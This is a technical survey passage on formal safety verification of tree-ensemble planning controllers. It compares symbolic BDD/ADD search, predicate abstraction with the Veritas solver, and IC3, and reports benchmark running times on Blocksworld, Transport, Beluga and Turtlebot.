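When the search finds an unsafe state, the user needs to know how the controller gets there. Schubert and Höller note that one can reconstruct the path but do not describe how. A standard way is to save the frontier of every round and work backwards:

1. Pick any unsafe state in the last frontier.
2. Use the transition relations in reverse to find the states that could lead to it in one step.
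3. Keep those that are in the previous frontier and in the region of the action concerned, and pick one.
4. Repeat from that state until reaching a start state.

In the unsafe version of the example, suppose the program picks (6, 2). The relations allow three predecessors: (5, 2) and (4, 2) through action a, and (6, 1) through action b. Only (4, 2) is in the previous frontier, and the controller picks a there, so the unsafe run is (4, 2) → (6, 2). No unsafe run is shorter, because the search found no unsafe state in the first round. One can check the run without trusting the verifier by running the controller on each state in the run and confirming that the operators allow the steps.

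Saving every frontier takes memory. A patent, *Time-memory tradeoff control in counterexample production*, describes computing the next set of states as the slowest part of this kind of search and recommends saving the sets to avoid recomputing them all. A program short of memory could save only some frontiers and recompute the others as needed.

With reversed relations, the whole search can also run backwards from the unsafe states. In the safe version of the example, this takes a single round, because the only way into the unsafe states from outside is action a at x = 5 with y < 4, and the controller picks b there. Backward search can take longer in other cases, because it may explore many states that lead to unsafe ones but that the controller never reaches from a start state. Schubert and Höller search only forwards.

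It is less clear whether a search for unsafe states should expand the most promising states first. Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, studied a similar idea for finding optimal plans, using estimates of the remaining distance to the goal. The estimates did not always help symbolic search, and even perfect estimates could make it exponentially slower. If the controller is safe, a forward search has to cover every state the controller can reach, whatever order it expands them in.

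### Computing the regions only on the frontier

The search described so far uses regions computed in advance for the whole state space. Schubert and Höller found that this computation usually takes longer than the search, often by orders of magnitude. Much of the work is unnecessary because the search only intersects each region with the current frontier, so parts of a region that never overlap the frontier don't affect the result.

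In Transport, for example, only about 33 million of the 1.8 × 10¹⁴ states can occur. To compute complete regions, the program must also determine what the controller would do in the rest, such as those with 15 packages at every location.

The incremental version therefore computes new regions in every round and makes them correct only on the frontier. It starts from the ADDs of the individual trees, A₁, …, A_K. In a round with frontier S, it simplifies each of them and adds the results:

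(A₁ ↓ S) + … + (A_K ↓ S).

The program then replaces each total with the winning action and extracts the regions as before. These regions may be wrong outside S, so the program must intersect them with the frontier.

The arrow stands for the constrain operator. The diagram A ↓ S has the same value as A for every state in S. For any other state, it has the value that A has for the nearest state in S. Somenzi defines the distance between two states as the sum of the weights of the bits in which they differ. Each bit has twice the weight of the bit tested after it in the diagram. This makes the operator easy to compute. The program walks through the diagrams of A and S together, and if one branch of a node contains no state in S, it drops the node and that branch and continues with the other.

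In the first round of the running example, the frontier is x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3. Every state in it has x < 5 and y < 4, so tree 1 shrinks to the constant (3, 0) and tree 2 to the constant (0, 2). Tree 3 still separates x < 2 from the rest, but its diagram shrinks from three decision nodes to two. The sum has the totals (3, 2) and (3, 2.5), and a has the higher total in both cases. The simplified diagram of tree 3 is wrong for some states outside the frontier. For x = 8, whose nearest value in the frontier is 0, it gives (0, 0) instead of (0, 0.5).

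In the second round, x = 5 and y ≤ 3, and all three trees become constants. Their sum is (0, 4.5), so b wins. This sum has one terminal and no decision nodes, while the full sum has five terminals and 11 decision nodes.

### Why this can save so much memory

In every round, the constrain operator limits the number of different totals, which can otherwise make the sum of the trees too large for memory. It replaces each state outside S with a nearby state in S. The replacement is the same in every tree because it depends only on S and the order of the bits, so the simplified trees always add up to a total that occurs somewhere in S. If the frontier has 1,000 states, the sum has at most 1,000 terminals, however many leaf combinations the ensemble has. The same limit applies to every intermediate sum.

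Somenzi proves that, for functions with the values 0 and 1, simplifying several functions and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then simplifying the result. The argument carries over to score vectors. The property requires a fixed order of the bits. If a program reorders the bits between two trees, the trees may use different replacements for the same state. The sum would still be right on the frontier but could contain extra totals elsewhere.

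A related operator called restrict lacks this property. Before simplifying a function, it removes from S the bits that the function does not depend on, so different trees can use different replacements. But restrict doesn't add new tests to a diagram, whereas constrain can. For example, suppose the frontier contains only (4, 0) and (7, 1), and the diagram tests the bits of y before those of x. Constrain then simplifies tree 1 to a diagram that tests the lowest bit of y and ignores x, although the tree itself tests only x.

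Here, the result is smaller than the original. But Somenzi warns that constrain can enlarge a diagram, most often when the set S has a large BDD and depends on many variables that the function does not. This could happen with tree controllers, because a shallow tree tests only a few variables, while a frontier may depend on all of them.

The program also has to handle an empty frontier separately. In round 7 of the running example, nothing is left after the program removes the goal state. In CUDD, the library that Schubert and Höller use, constraining an ADD to the empty set returns 0, according to *src/bdd/cudd/cuddGenCof.c File Reference*. In the version that numbers its score vectors, 0 stands for "false" and not for a vector, so the program should stop the search before simplifying the trees.

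### When computing the regions once is better

The incremental version expands each state only once, but it repeats the operations on the trees in every round. With 20 trees and 60 rounds, it simplifies a tree 1,200 times and adds diagrams 1,140 times, whereas computing the regions once takes 19 additions. The incremental version is faster only if the diagrams in each round are small enough to make up for the repetition. When the full regions take a second or two to compute, as for the benchmarks with four blocks, it can save little time.

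Repetition does not explain every failure. On two larger benchmark controllers, with 20 and 30 trees of depth up to 15, box splitting finished but the incremental version did not. The versions that add the ADDs only once also failed on both, so the sums were probably too large even when restricted to the frontier. Box splitting could also work incrementally, by dropping any box that contains no frontier state, but Schubert and Höller tried the incremental approach only with ADDs.

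Complete regions can also be reused because they depend only on the controller. They remain valid if the start states, the unsafe states or the effects of the actions change. To check ten properties of one controller, a user can compute its regions once, whereas the incremental version would have to start again for each property that requires a new search.

Complete regions would also allow other search methods. Searching round by round can produce large intermediate diagrams, even if the diagram of the final reached set is small. A method called saturation often avoids this by working from the bottom of the diagram upwards and applying each operator repeatedly to the parts it affects. It works best when each operator involves few variables, which is less likely with a controller because whether an operator applies may depend on every variable the trees test.

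Brand and colleagues developed an alternative, called REACH, that also builds the result partly from the bottom up but accepts a single relation for all the operators. In tests on 692 problems without learned controllers, it was often faster than saturation, especially when the relations involved many variables at once. It is therefore promising for verifying tree controllers, but the relation would have to include the regions from the start, so the program could not compute them one frontier at a time.

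## Checking safety with solver queries instead of computed regions

Proving a controller safe may require much less information than its action regions contain. In the running example, the controller is safe because it never moves right from x = 5 while y is below 4. A solver can confirm this without computing any region. It takes a list of conditions and either returns values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist.

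Predicate abstraction, the main alternative to symbolic search, builds a whole safety proof from solver queries. Vinzent and colleagues adapted it to neural controllers in 2022, and Jain and colleagues extended it to tree ensembles in 2024.

### Grouping states by predicates

A predicate is a condition on the state, such as x ≥ 6 or x ≤ y. Predicate abstraction groups together states that satisfy exactly the same predicates, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ groups, however many states there are. It then builds a graph with an edge from one group to another if the controller can move the system from some state in the first to some state in the second in one step.

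In the running example, the start states have x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3, and the unsafe states have x ≥ 6 and y ≤ 3. The predicates x ≥ 6 and y ≤ 3 give four groups. All the start states are in the group with x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 3. To find out whether action a leads from this group to the unsafe one, the program asks a solver for a current state (x, y) and a next state (x′, y′) that meet four conditions:

- x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 3, so the current state is in the start group;
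- x′ ≥ 6 and y′ ≤ 3, so the next state is unsafe;
- x ≤ 8, x′ = x + 1 and y′ = y, as the operator for a requires;
- the controller picks a in (x, y).

The first three conditions have solutions, such as x = 5 and y = 0. All four together have no solution, because x must be 5 and the controller picks b there. Action b does not change x, so it cannot lead to the unsafe group either. The remaining queries show that the controller can go from the start group only to the group with x ≤ 5 and y ≥ 4, and from there only to the group with x ≥ 6 and y ≥ 4. No path leads to the unsafe group, so the controller is safe.

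This argument is valid because every step of the controller has an edge in the graph, so every run follows some path. Software verifiers have used predicate abstraction since the late 1990s, but without the fourth condition. In the example, leaving that condition out would add an edge from the start group to the unsafe group.

Twenty predicates can give a million groups and a trillion pairs, so the program explores only groups that it can reach from the start. Vinzent and colleagues also run faster queries first. One checks whether the controller ever picks a given action in a group. If it never does, the program can skip all of that action's operators and their possible target groups. Another query leaves out the controller and checks whether the environment permits the step. Vinzent and colleagues found that without such shortcuts, their method was impractical for neural controllers.

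### Removing false alarms

A path to an unsafe group does not always correspond to a real run. Suppose the predicates in the running example are x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3. The controller can step from x = 4 to x = 5, so the graph has an edge from the start group to the group with x ≥ 5 and y ≤ 3. That group counts as unsafe because it also contains the unsafe states. But the controller enters it only at x = 5, which is safe, and then moves up. Adding the predicate x ≥ 6 separates x = 5 from the unsafe states and removes the false alarm.

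In the 2022 version, the user had to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated their selection with a loop:

1. Build the graph for the current predicates. If no path leads from a start state to an unsafe one, report that the controller is safe.
2. Otherwise, check whether the path found corresponds to a real run. If it does, report that the controller is unsafe.
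3. If it does not, add predicates that rule out this path and return to step 1.

If there are finitely many states and each round splits at least one group, the loop must end, at the latest when every group contains a single state. The method is useful only if the loop ends long before that, which depends on the predicates it adds. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues look for predicates specific to the controller. This makes sense because a false alarm may consist of steps that the environment permits but the controller never takes.

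### How Veritas answers a query

The difficult condition in each query is that the controller picks a certain action. Jain and colleagues check it with Veritas, which Devos and colleagues developed. Veritas searches the permitted box for the largest value of the action's margin, which is its total score minus the highest total of any other action. If the largest margin is positive, the controller picks the action somewhere in the box.

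In the running example, b's margin over a is the sum of the three trees' contributions. Tree 1 contributes −3 if x < 5 and 2 otherwise. Tree 2 contributes 2 if y < 4 and −3 otherwise. Tree 3 contributes 0 if x < 2 and 0.5 otherwise.

Veritas builds leaf combinations one tree at a time and always extends the most promising one. It rates a partial combination by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the best value that each remaining tree can still contribute within the current box. The search for a state where b wins goes as follows:

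1. For tree 1, the leaf x ≥ 5 can lead to a margin of 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5, but x < 5 can lead to at most −3 + 2 + 0.5 = −0.5. Veritas continues with x ≥ 5.
2. For tree 2, the leaf y < 4 keeps the possible margin at 4.5, but y ≥ 4 reduces it to −0.5. Veritas continues with y < 4.
3. For tree 3, only the leaf x ≥ 2 overlaps the current box. The combination is complete, with a margin of 4.5.

If the query allows only states with y ≥ 4, the best possible margin is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so Veritas can return "no" before choosing any leaf.

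These estimates are tighter than the early tests in Schubert and Höller's box splitting because they exclude leaves that no input in the current box can reach, but Veritas has to recompute them for each new box.

The search also provides an upper bound on the margin at any time, and the bound falls as the search continues. Devos and colleagues describe a variant that gives less weight to the remaining trees, so it reaches complete combinations sooner. The margin of any complete combination is a lower bound. A positive lower bound or an upper bound of at most zero is enough to answer a yes/no query. The problem is still NP-hard, so some queries may take a very long time.

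### Adding constraints as penalty trees

Veritas can restrict its search only to one interval per variable, but queries for predicate abstraction also contain conditions that link variables, such as x′ = x + 1. Jain and colleagues therefore give the ensemble extra inputs for the next state and encode each linking condition as additional trees. These trees heavily reduce the score of the action in the query wherever the condition fails.

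The paper's example is the constraint y − x = 3. The pair x = 1 and y = 3 violates it, so that pair gets its own tree, which tests whether x is 1 and y is 3. If both are true, the tree returns a large negative number δ, and otherwise it returns 0. Every other violating pair gets a similar tree. If x and y each range from 0 to 9, seven of the 100 pairs satisfy the constraint and the other 93 each need a tree.

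The penalty δ is a lower bound on every action's total minus an upper bound on the same totals. In the running example, these bounds are 0 and 6, so δ = −6. A penalised action then has a total of at most 6 − 6 = 0, and every other action has at least 0, so the target's margin cannot be positive. If the state satisfies the constraint, the extra trees add nothing and the original scores determine the action.

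The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint. Jain and colleagues consider this acceptable because constraints in these tasks typically involve few variables. But the number of trees also depends on the variables' ranges. If x has a million values, nearly 10¹² pairs (x, x′) violate x′ = x + 1.

For real-valued variables, listing every violation is impossible, so Jain and colleagues use the intervals between the ensemble's thresholds. Suppose the constraint is y − x = 1 and the only thresholds are 1.3 for x and 2.4 for y. When x < 1.3, the constraint requires y < 2.3, so no state with x < 1.3 and y ≥ 2.4 satisfies it. A single tree penalises that whole combination of intervals. Other combinations may contain states that violate the constraint, but each also contains a state that satisfies it and reaches the same leaves, so the answer to the query is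 still correct.

This reasoning works for one constraint but not always for several. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1 and the trees have no thresholds in that range. Some states satisfy y = x and others satisfy y = x + 0.1, so neither constraint produces a penalty, although no state satisfies both. Jain and colleagues overlook this case in their theorem for several constraints. Veritas could then report a step that does not exist, which may cause a false alarm but can't make an unsafe controller look safe. Checking the constraints jointly would solve the problem but would involve more combinations.

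A condition may consist of alternatives joined by "or". Trying every combination for ten conditions with three alternatives each would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 separate queries. Jain and colleagues need only one query because they add a switch variable for each alternative. Setting a switch to 0 activates the penalties for violating that alternative, and one more tree per condition applies a penalty if none of that condition's switches is 0. A solution without penalties must therefore satisfy at least one alternative of every condition.

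### Filtering out inapplicable actions

An action is applicable in a state if the guard of at least one of its operators holds there. With applicability filtering, the controller picks the highest-scoring applicable action, so it can no longer count as safe because it picked an inapplicable one. But the filter makes queries harder, because the choice now depends on the guards of all the actions.

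Jain and colleagues encode the filter by penalising every rival action where it is inapplicable. This alone can give wrong answers. In the running example, the state x = 9, y = 2 has totals of 0 for a and 4.5 for b, and a is inapplicable because x cannot exceed 9. Suppose the query is whether b leads from this state to one with y′ ≥ 4. It does not, so a penalty lowers b's total to −1.5. But a is also penalised, which lowers its total to −6, so b still has the higher total and Veritas would wrongly return "yes". Jain and colleagues therefore add a dummy action, "noop", whose score is always the lower bound on all unpenalised totals, here 0. Noop then scores higher than b, and Veritas correctly returns "no".

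Penalties on rivals add a further complication because they increase the target's margin. If a rival has several operators, its applicability is an "or" condition with switches. As Jain and colleagues describe the encoding, Veritas can set all these switches to 1, which penalises the rival even where it is applicable. This can only add steps that don't exist. With real-valued variables, however, the interval encoding may fail to penalise an inapplicable rival and so hide a real step, which could invalidate a proof. Jain and colleagues' only real-valued task avoids this problem because all its actions are always applicable.

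### Tree controllers compared with their neural teachers

Jain and colleagues trained their tree controllers to imitate neural ones. For tasks with whole-number variables, they ran each neural controller from 5,000 random start states and recorded the states it visited and the scores it gave each action. They trained random forests and gradient-boosted ensembles on these records, with 5 to 30 trees and depth limits from 4 to 15. They tested each ensemble from 10,000 start states, discarded any that behaved unsafely, and kept the highest-reward forest and the highest-reward boosted ensemble. Each verification run was limited to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

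The tasks included Blocksworld, two versions of Transport, and Beluga. In Beluga, aircraft parts arrive in an arbitrary order, and the controller has to store some on racks until the factory requests them. A state is unsafe if every rack is occupied. For the original version of Transport, reinforcement learning produced no useful controller, so Jain and colleagues wrote one by hand, trained a neural network to imitate it, and then trained trees to imitate the network.

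Fidelity, the share of tested states in which the trees and their teachers pick the same action, was close to 1.00 in almost all cases, and the trees reached the goal about as often as their teachers did. The exception was Beluga, where training a good ensemble was sometimes difficult.

With one exception in Transport, the trees were faster to verify than their teachers, often by orders of magnitude. Some took seconds to prove safe, while verification of their teachers was still running after 12 hours. This is good evidence for using trees when a proof is essential, although some of the difference may come from the solvers, since the trees were verified with Veritas and the neural controllers with Marabou, a solver for neural networks. A proof for a tree controller also doesn't apply to its teacher, because even at a fidelity of 0.999 the two may act differently in one of every thousand tested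 states.

### Veritas compared with general-purpose tools

To measure how much Veritas contributed, Jain and colleagues also ran predicate abstraction on the trees with two general-purpose solvers. Z3 handles logical combinations of constraints, and Gurobi solves optimisation problems with linear constraints and whole-number variables. Gurobi was competitive on the smallest Blocksworld tasks. In every other comparison, Veritas was at least ten times as fast.

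The comparison with nuXmv, a general-purpose verification program, was much closer. Jain and colleagues translated the controllers and tasks into its input language and tried six of its methods. The one most similar to theirs, explicit predicate abstraction, ran out of memory on every task. But other nuXmv methods did well on tree controllers:

| Task | Result for tree controllers |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Predicate abstraction with Veritas was better |
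| Transport | Predicate abstraction with Veritas was mostly better |
| Transport with an extra input, and Beluga, unfiltered | About equal |
| Transport with an extra input, and Beluga, filtered | Some nuXmv methods were better |

The best nuXmv method varied between tasks, so a user would have to try several. On neural controllers, nuXmv succeeded only in finding unsafe runs in Transport. A general-purpose tool can therefore be a practical option for verifying trees, even though it is nearly useless for the networks they imitate.

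### A robot with real-valued sensors

Jain and colleagues also verified controllers for Turtlebot, a small robot that measures its distance to obstacles with laser sensors and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Guy Amir and colleagues had trained neural controllers for it and checked whether the controllers ever drive the robot into an obstacle directly ahead. Jain and colleagues extended this check to whole runs that begin K steps from the nearest obstacle.

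The sensor readings change non-linearly as the robot moves, and the constraints cannot express this exactly. After each action, the model therefore allows a range of readings that includes all the real ones. A proof of safety in this model also holds for the original equations, but an unsafe run found in the model may not be possible under those equations.

One of the two neural teachers was safe in the single-step check. For this controller and the trees that imitated it, verification time did not increase with K because the method always found the same small reason for safety. The other teacher was unsafe, and verification time grew with K for the network and the boosted trees but not for the random forests.

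Both kinds of trees trained on the unsafe teacher were safe. In the last step before the wall, they turned where their teacher drove forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the difference. Imitation could just as easily introduce an unsafe decision, so each tree controller needs its own proof. All the nuXmv methods ran out of time or memory on Turtlebot.

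### Bounded model checking and IC3

In bounded model checking, a solver searches for an entire unsafe run of up to k steps. The query contains a copy of the state variables for each point in the run and a copy of the controller for each step. For a controller with 20 trees and a run of 28 steps, the query contains 560 trees. Predicate abstraction needs only one copy of the controller per query, which Vinzent and colleagues cite as its advantage over bounded model checking.

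A solution to the bounded query is a real unsafe run. If there is no solution, longer runs may still be unsafe. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) note that bounded model checking can verify decision-tree controllers over a limited number of discrete steps. They also prove that verification over a limited time is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

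IC3 can prove safety for runs of any length using queries about single steps. Somenzi and Bradley explain in *IC3* that it builds a series of small lemmas instead of trying to prove the whole property at once. Suppose the unsafe states in the running example were those with x ≥ 6 and y ≥ 5. A solver would find a step from the safe state (5, 5) to the unsafe state (6, 5). IC3 would then look for a simple fact showing that (5, 5) is unreachable, such as y ≤ 4. This holds in every start state, and no step can make it false, because the controller picks b only when y < 4. It also rules out every unsafe state, so the proof is complete.

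A lemma may at first hold only for runs up to a certain length. IC3 therefore keeps a separate approximation of the states reachable within each number of steps and refines them as it finds more lemmas.

Jain and colleagues suggested adapting nuXmv's more competitive methods to tree ensembles. Cascioli and colleagues have since used a version of IC3 for tree ensembles. It proved three repaired controllers safe beyond the three that predicate abstraction had verified. They cite this IC3 version only as an anonymous 2025 manuscript in preparation, so its encoding and its performance on other controllers remain unclear.

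### Extensions to probabilities and logical networks

In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues extended predicate abstraction for neural controllers to decide whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit. Repeating the check with different limits gives upper and lower bounds on the probability. The graph of groups is fairly easy to adapt, but removing false alarms becomes much harder because a single path may no longer be enough to show a violation. For example, if the limit is 5%, two unsafe paths with a probability of 3% each can together exceed it, and either path may be a false alarm. The method produced useful bounds in experiments, whereas existing probabilistic verification tools were ineffective on the same kind of controller.

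Putrich and colleagues applied predicate abstraction to formula neural networks, which combine yes/no conditions with "and" and "or" and score each action by a weighted sum of the results. They only had to replace Marabou with Z3 and encode the new controllers for it. The method had reached a verdict on only five of the 26 ordinary neural controllers within 24 hours and 16 gigabytes of memory. Under the same limits, it reached a verdict on 12 tasks for formula networks that learned only which action the teacher picked, and on 16 for those that learned the teacher's scores. The largest reductions in time were from 1,523 to 35 seconds and from 22,528 to 43 seconds.

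These counts favour formula networks, because Putrich and colleagues trained 12 for each combination of task and training method, then chose the one with the best verification result. Most verdicts were "unsafe". The networks trained on scores had four proofs of safety, as many as the ordinary networks, but often reached the goal much less reliably.

Using conditions from the task description as inputs, such as x = y + 1, instead of one input for every value of every variable, made the rules shorter and left fewer tasks without a verdict. For networks trained on actions, the average rule fell from 47 conditions to 6, and the number of tasks without a verdict fell from 19 to 14. For networks trained on scores, the average rule fell from 65 conditions to 8, and the number of tasks without a verdict fell from 21 to 10.

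### Computed regions compared with single queries

A query gives much less information than a region, because it returns only one example or shows that none exists. Veritas returns a box, but the box covers only one leaf combination. To assemble the region of a in the running example, a program would need five queries, excluding each returned box before the next query, and a sixth to confirm that nothing is left. For a large ensemble, this would amount to listing all the leaf combinations.

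With exact regions, symbolic search also computes exact sets of next states, so any unsafe state it finds is reachable in the model. There are no false alarms to remove and no predicates to choose. This probably helps explain why Schubert and Höller's incremental version was usually faster than predicate abstraction on the benchmarks used for both.

Queries have the advantage when a simple reason for safety covers very long runs. Suppose x in the running example ranged up to 999,999 and the goal moved there. Symbolic search would need nearly a million rounds to follow the controller to the right, but the two predicates would still give four groups and the same proof. The same effect appeared in Turtlebot when the distance to the obstacle grew.

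Queries can also handle real-valued variables, which BDDs cannot represent exactly with a fixed number of bits. They work for any controller a solver can analyse, including neural networks, whereas both of Schubert and Höller's methods for computing regions depend on the thresholds and leaves of trees.

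## Running times on shared benchmarks

Schubert and Höller compared their methods with predicate abstraction on 30 tree controllers that Jain and colleagues had trained. Each run used one processor thread and was limited to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Schubert and Höller built their program on the same code as the predicate-abstraction verifier and ran both on the same kind of machine, so the hardware and surrounding software should explain little of the difference in running times.

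### The tasks and the controllers

The controllers come from Blocksworld, Transport and Beluga. Blocksworld has versions with four, six and eight blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. Four of the six Transport controllers have an extra input, the number of packages to the left of the truck. Beluga, the task of storing aircraft parts on racks, has three sizes, numbered 4 to 6.

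Eighteen of the 30 controllers are for Blocksworld. Some of these are cost-aware, meaning their inputs include some of the counters that go up when a move fails. The others are cost-ignoring.

The ensembles cover the full range of sizes that Jain and colleagues tried in training, from 5 to 30 trees with depth limits from 4 to 15. When several ensembles earned the same reward and reached the goal equally often, Jain and colleagues kept the shallowest, and if there was still a tie, the one with the fewest trees. This selection biases the benchmark towards small ensembles.

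### How many controllers each method solved

The incremental ADD version, which recomputes the regions for each frontier, reached a verdict on 27 of the 30 controllers. Predicate abstraction solved 26, box splitting solved 25, and the two versions that add the ADDs in advance solved 20 each. All the verdicts were "safe" except on one Transport controller.

Every method solved the same 19 controllers, including all ten for four blocks and all four with the extra Transport input. The ranking therefore depends on the other 11. The table gives the running times for those 11 in seconds, with a range for the six versions of box splitting. A dash means the run exceeded the time or memory limit.

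| Controller | Trees, depth limit | Box splitting | ADDs in advance | Incremental ADDs | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, boosted, cost-aware | 20, 8 | – | – | 138 | 3,153 |
| 6 blocks, forest, cost-aware | 10, 10 | 430–1,776 | – | 12 | 2,118 |
| 6 blocks, boosted, cost-ignoring | 20, 8 | 475–549 | – | 8 | 58 |
| 8 blocks, boosted, cost-aware | 20, 8 | – | – | – | – |
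| 8 blocks, forest, cost-aware | 5, 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | – |
| 8 blocks, boosted, cost-ignoring | 30, 8 | – | – | 1,459 | 12,140 |
| 8 blocks, forest, cost-ignoring | 30, 15 | 4,339–5,000 | – | – | – |
| Transport, forest | 20, 15 | 3,472–8,688 | – | – | – |
| Beluga 5, forest | 30, 6 | 210–298 | – | under 0.5 | 15 |
| Beluga 6, boosted | 10, 4 | – | – | 1 | 20 |
| Beluga 6, forest | 20, 6 | – | – | 4 | 26 |

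The incremental version solved every controller that predicate abstraction solved and only one more, a forest for eight blocks. On the 26 controllers that both methods solved, the incremental version took about 28 minutes in total, while predicate abstraction took about 5.2 hours. Predicate abstraction was faster on only two of them, both for four blocks, and only by about a second.

Box splitting solved two large forests on which every other method failed, so box splitting and the incremental version together solved 29 of the 30 controllers. A user with two processor cores could run both at once. With one core, starting with the incremental version makes sense because it solved 27 controllers, 25 of them in 12 seconds or less.

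The cost-aware boosted ensemble for eight blocks is the only controller that no method solved. Unsafe runs of up to 28 steps have been ruled out, but the searches that finished on the other eight-block controllers needed 38 to 79 rounds, so a longer unsafe run is quite possible.

### Why the methods fail on different controllers

The two boosted ensembles for six blocks both have 20 trees with a depth limit of 8, and both searches took 80 rounds. The main difference is that only one can test cost counters. With the counters, the incremental version took 138 seconds instead of 8, predicate abstraction took 3,153 seconds instead of 58, and box splitting failed instead of finishing in about 500 seconds. The likely reason is that the trees can test more variables, so fewer leaf combinations contradict themselves and more boxes are non-empty. But the two ensembles imitate different neural networks,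 so the counters may not explain the whole difference.

On the cost-aware forest for six blocks, the fastest box-splitting version took 430 seconds, mostly to compute complete regions. The incremental version avoided much of this work and took 12 seconds.

This advantage disappeared on the two forests with a depth limit of 15 and at least 20 trees, probably because a large frontier still allows too many different totals. In Transport, the first frontier alone contains nearly 12 million states, compared with 202 in six-block Blocksworld. Box splitting can probably handle these forests because it never stores the totals.

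Box splitting took 4 or 5 seconds on a forest for six blocks with the same depth limit of 15 but only five trees. Every other method solved it too, so depth alone did not cause the difficulty.

Predicate abstraction failed on one of the smallest ensembles in the table, the cost-aware forest for eight blocks, which has five trees of depth at most 6. Every version of symbolic search solved it in about 10 seconds or less. Queries about such a small ensemble should be fast, so the proof probably needed too many groups. If the controller's choices depend on the cost counters, the predicates may have to distinguish many counter values. This would also explain why predicate abstraction solved a 30-tree, eight-block ensemble that ignores the counters.

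The size of the state space was a poor predictor of running time. The extra input in Transport enlarges the state space by adding a variable, yet every method verified all four controllers with this input in 12 seconds or less. These controllers have five or ten trees with a depth limit of 4 or 8, whereas the forest without the extra input has 20 trees with a limit of 15. A well-chosen input may therefore make verification easier by making a smaller ensemble good enough.

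The number of rounds did not predict the running time well either. The searches for four blocks took 124 to 166 rounds, about twice as many as for six blocks, but all finished within 4 seconds. On these small tasks, computing the regions in advance was usually about a second faster than recomputing them in every round.

The two ways of adding the ADDs in advance solved the same 20 controllers, but the version with numbered score vectors was sometimes much faster than the one with a separate ADD for each action. It took 13 seconds instead of 110 on the five-tree forest for six blocks, and 17 instead of 118 on the boosted Transport controller. Transport has only four actions, so the extra copies of the trees do not fully explain the sevenfold difference. The slower version must also compute the highest total and compare every action with it.

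### Early stopping and the order of the trees

Schubert and Höller ran box splitting with three tests for a base case and two orders for processing the trees. All six versions solved the same 25 controllers, so stopping early did not change which controllers could be verified within the limits, but it did affect the running time on some of the harder ones. The table shows the five controllers that took more than 100 seconds, with the depth-first time before the slash and the round-robin time after it.

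| Controller | All leaves | Bounds on totals | Uncatchable leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, forest, cost-aware | 1,691 / 1,776 | 1,319 / 657 | 1,176 / 430 |
| 6 blocks, boosted, cost-ignoring | 475 / 487 | 512 / 549 | 496 / 521 |
| 8 blocks, forest, cost-ignoring | 4,507 / 4,339 | 4,951 / 4,935 | 5,000 / 4,844 |
| Transport, forest | 8,688 / 8,419 | 7,659 / 4,919 | 5,962 / 3,472 |
| Beluga 5, forest | 269 / 278 | 298 / 247 | 247 / 210 |

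The leader test with round-robin order was the fastest version on three of the five benchmarks. On the cost-aware forest for six blocks, it was about four times as fast as waiting for all the leaves. The leader test was faster than the bounds test in nine of the ten comparisons where both used the same order, which suggests that comparing two actions within the same leaf is worth the extra memory.

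Both early tests made the program slightly slower on the two cost-ignoring controllers. These controllers have fewer inputs, so the first few trees may split the states so finely that the remaining trees rarely split a box again. Stopping early would then skip only a few quick steps, but the program would still have to run the test at every node.

With the all-leaves test, the order changed the time by at most about 5%, as expected when the number of boxes stays the same. With the early tests, round-robin was faster on all four forests. Depth-first was faster on the boosted ensemble, and on the boosted Transport controller, where all times were 12 seconds or less.

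The way the ensembles are trained could explain this. Each tree in a random forest predicts the full scores, so no single tree determines the outcome, and narrowing all of them a little at a time is more effective. For gradient boosting, Jain and colleagues used learning rates of 0.4 to 0.8, so each tree applies 40% to 80% of the correction it has learned. The first few trees therefore account for most of the score, and resolving them completely gives the program more information. Two boosted ensembles are too few to confirm this, but users lose nothing by trying round-robin first for forests and depth-first for boosted trees.

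### Verifiers missing from the comparison

The experiment's only competing method was predicate abstraction, which may not have been the fastest available, since some nuXmv methods had matched it on Beluga and on Transport with the extra input. The experiment also left out IC3, which Cascioli and colleagues used to prove repaired controllers safe for eight-block Blocksworld and the two smaller Beluga tasks. One of those Beluga controllers had 39 trees, nine more than the largest ensemble that Schubert and Höller tested. Cascioli and colleagues used a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, and a direct comparison would need the same controllers and the same limits.

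More memory might also change the ranking among the symbolic methods. The ADD versions would probably benefit most, because large sums are their main weakness. It is unclear how any of the methods would handle hundreds of trees. All 30 controllers came from the same training procedure and only three families of planning tasks, so even a clear lead on this benchmark may not carry over to controllers trained differently.

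### Impossible actions and the Beluga results

Jain and colleagues chose their ensembles by running them with the applicability filter, which rules out impossible actions. Schubert and Höller verified the same ensembles without the filter and also turned it off for predicate abstraction, which keeps the comparison between methods fair. But removing the filter changes the controllers, because they can then end a run by picking an impossible action.

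This may explain a strange result in Beluga. Five of the six searches ended after one round with the verdict "safe", although no controller could store and deliver several parts in one step. Schubert and Höller do not comment on this. Most likely, these controllers pick an impossible action in every start state, so the search finds no next states. The filter would have hidden such choices when Jain and colleagues selected the ensembles.

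The task is not safe for every controller. Cascioli and colleagues trained other Beluga ensembles that could pick only possible actions, and before repair these were unsafe when started from between 98.7% and 100% of the start states. Another explanation is that the first action always leads back to a start state, which would also leave the search with nothing new to explore. Anyone with the benchmark files could settle the question by checking the guards of the actions chosen in the start states.

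The search for the boosted Transport controller also took only one round, but it stopped because it found an unsafe state. A run may begin with a loaded truck next to the bridge, so driving forward once can break the rule.

If the Beluga controllers do pick impossible actions, the five proofs are correct but don't show how the controllers would handle parts. Counting them also favours the incremental version, which only had to compute the regions for the start states. Of the other 25 controllers, the incremental version solved 22, predicate abstraction and box splitting 21 each, and the ADDs computed in advance 17.

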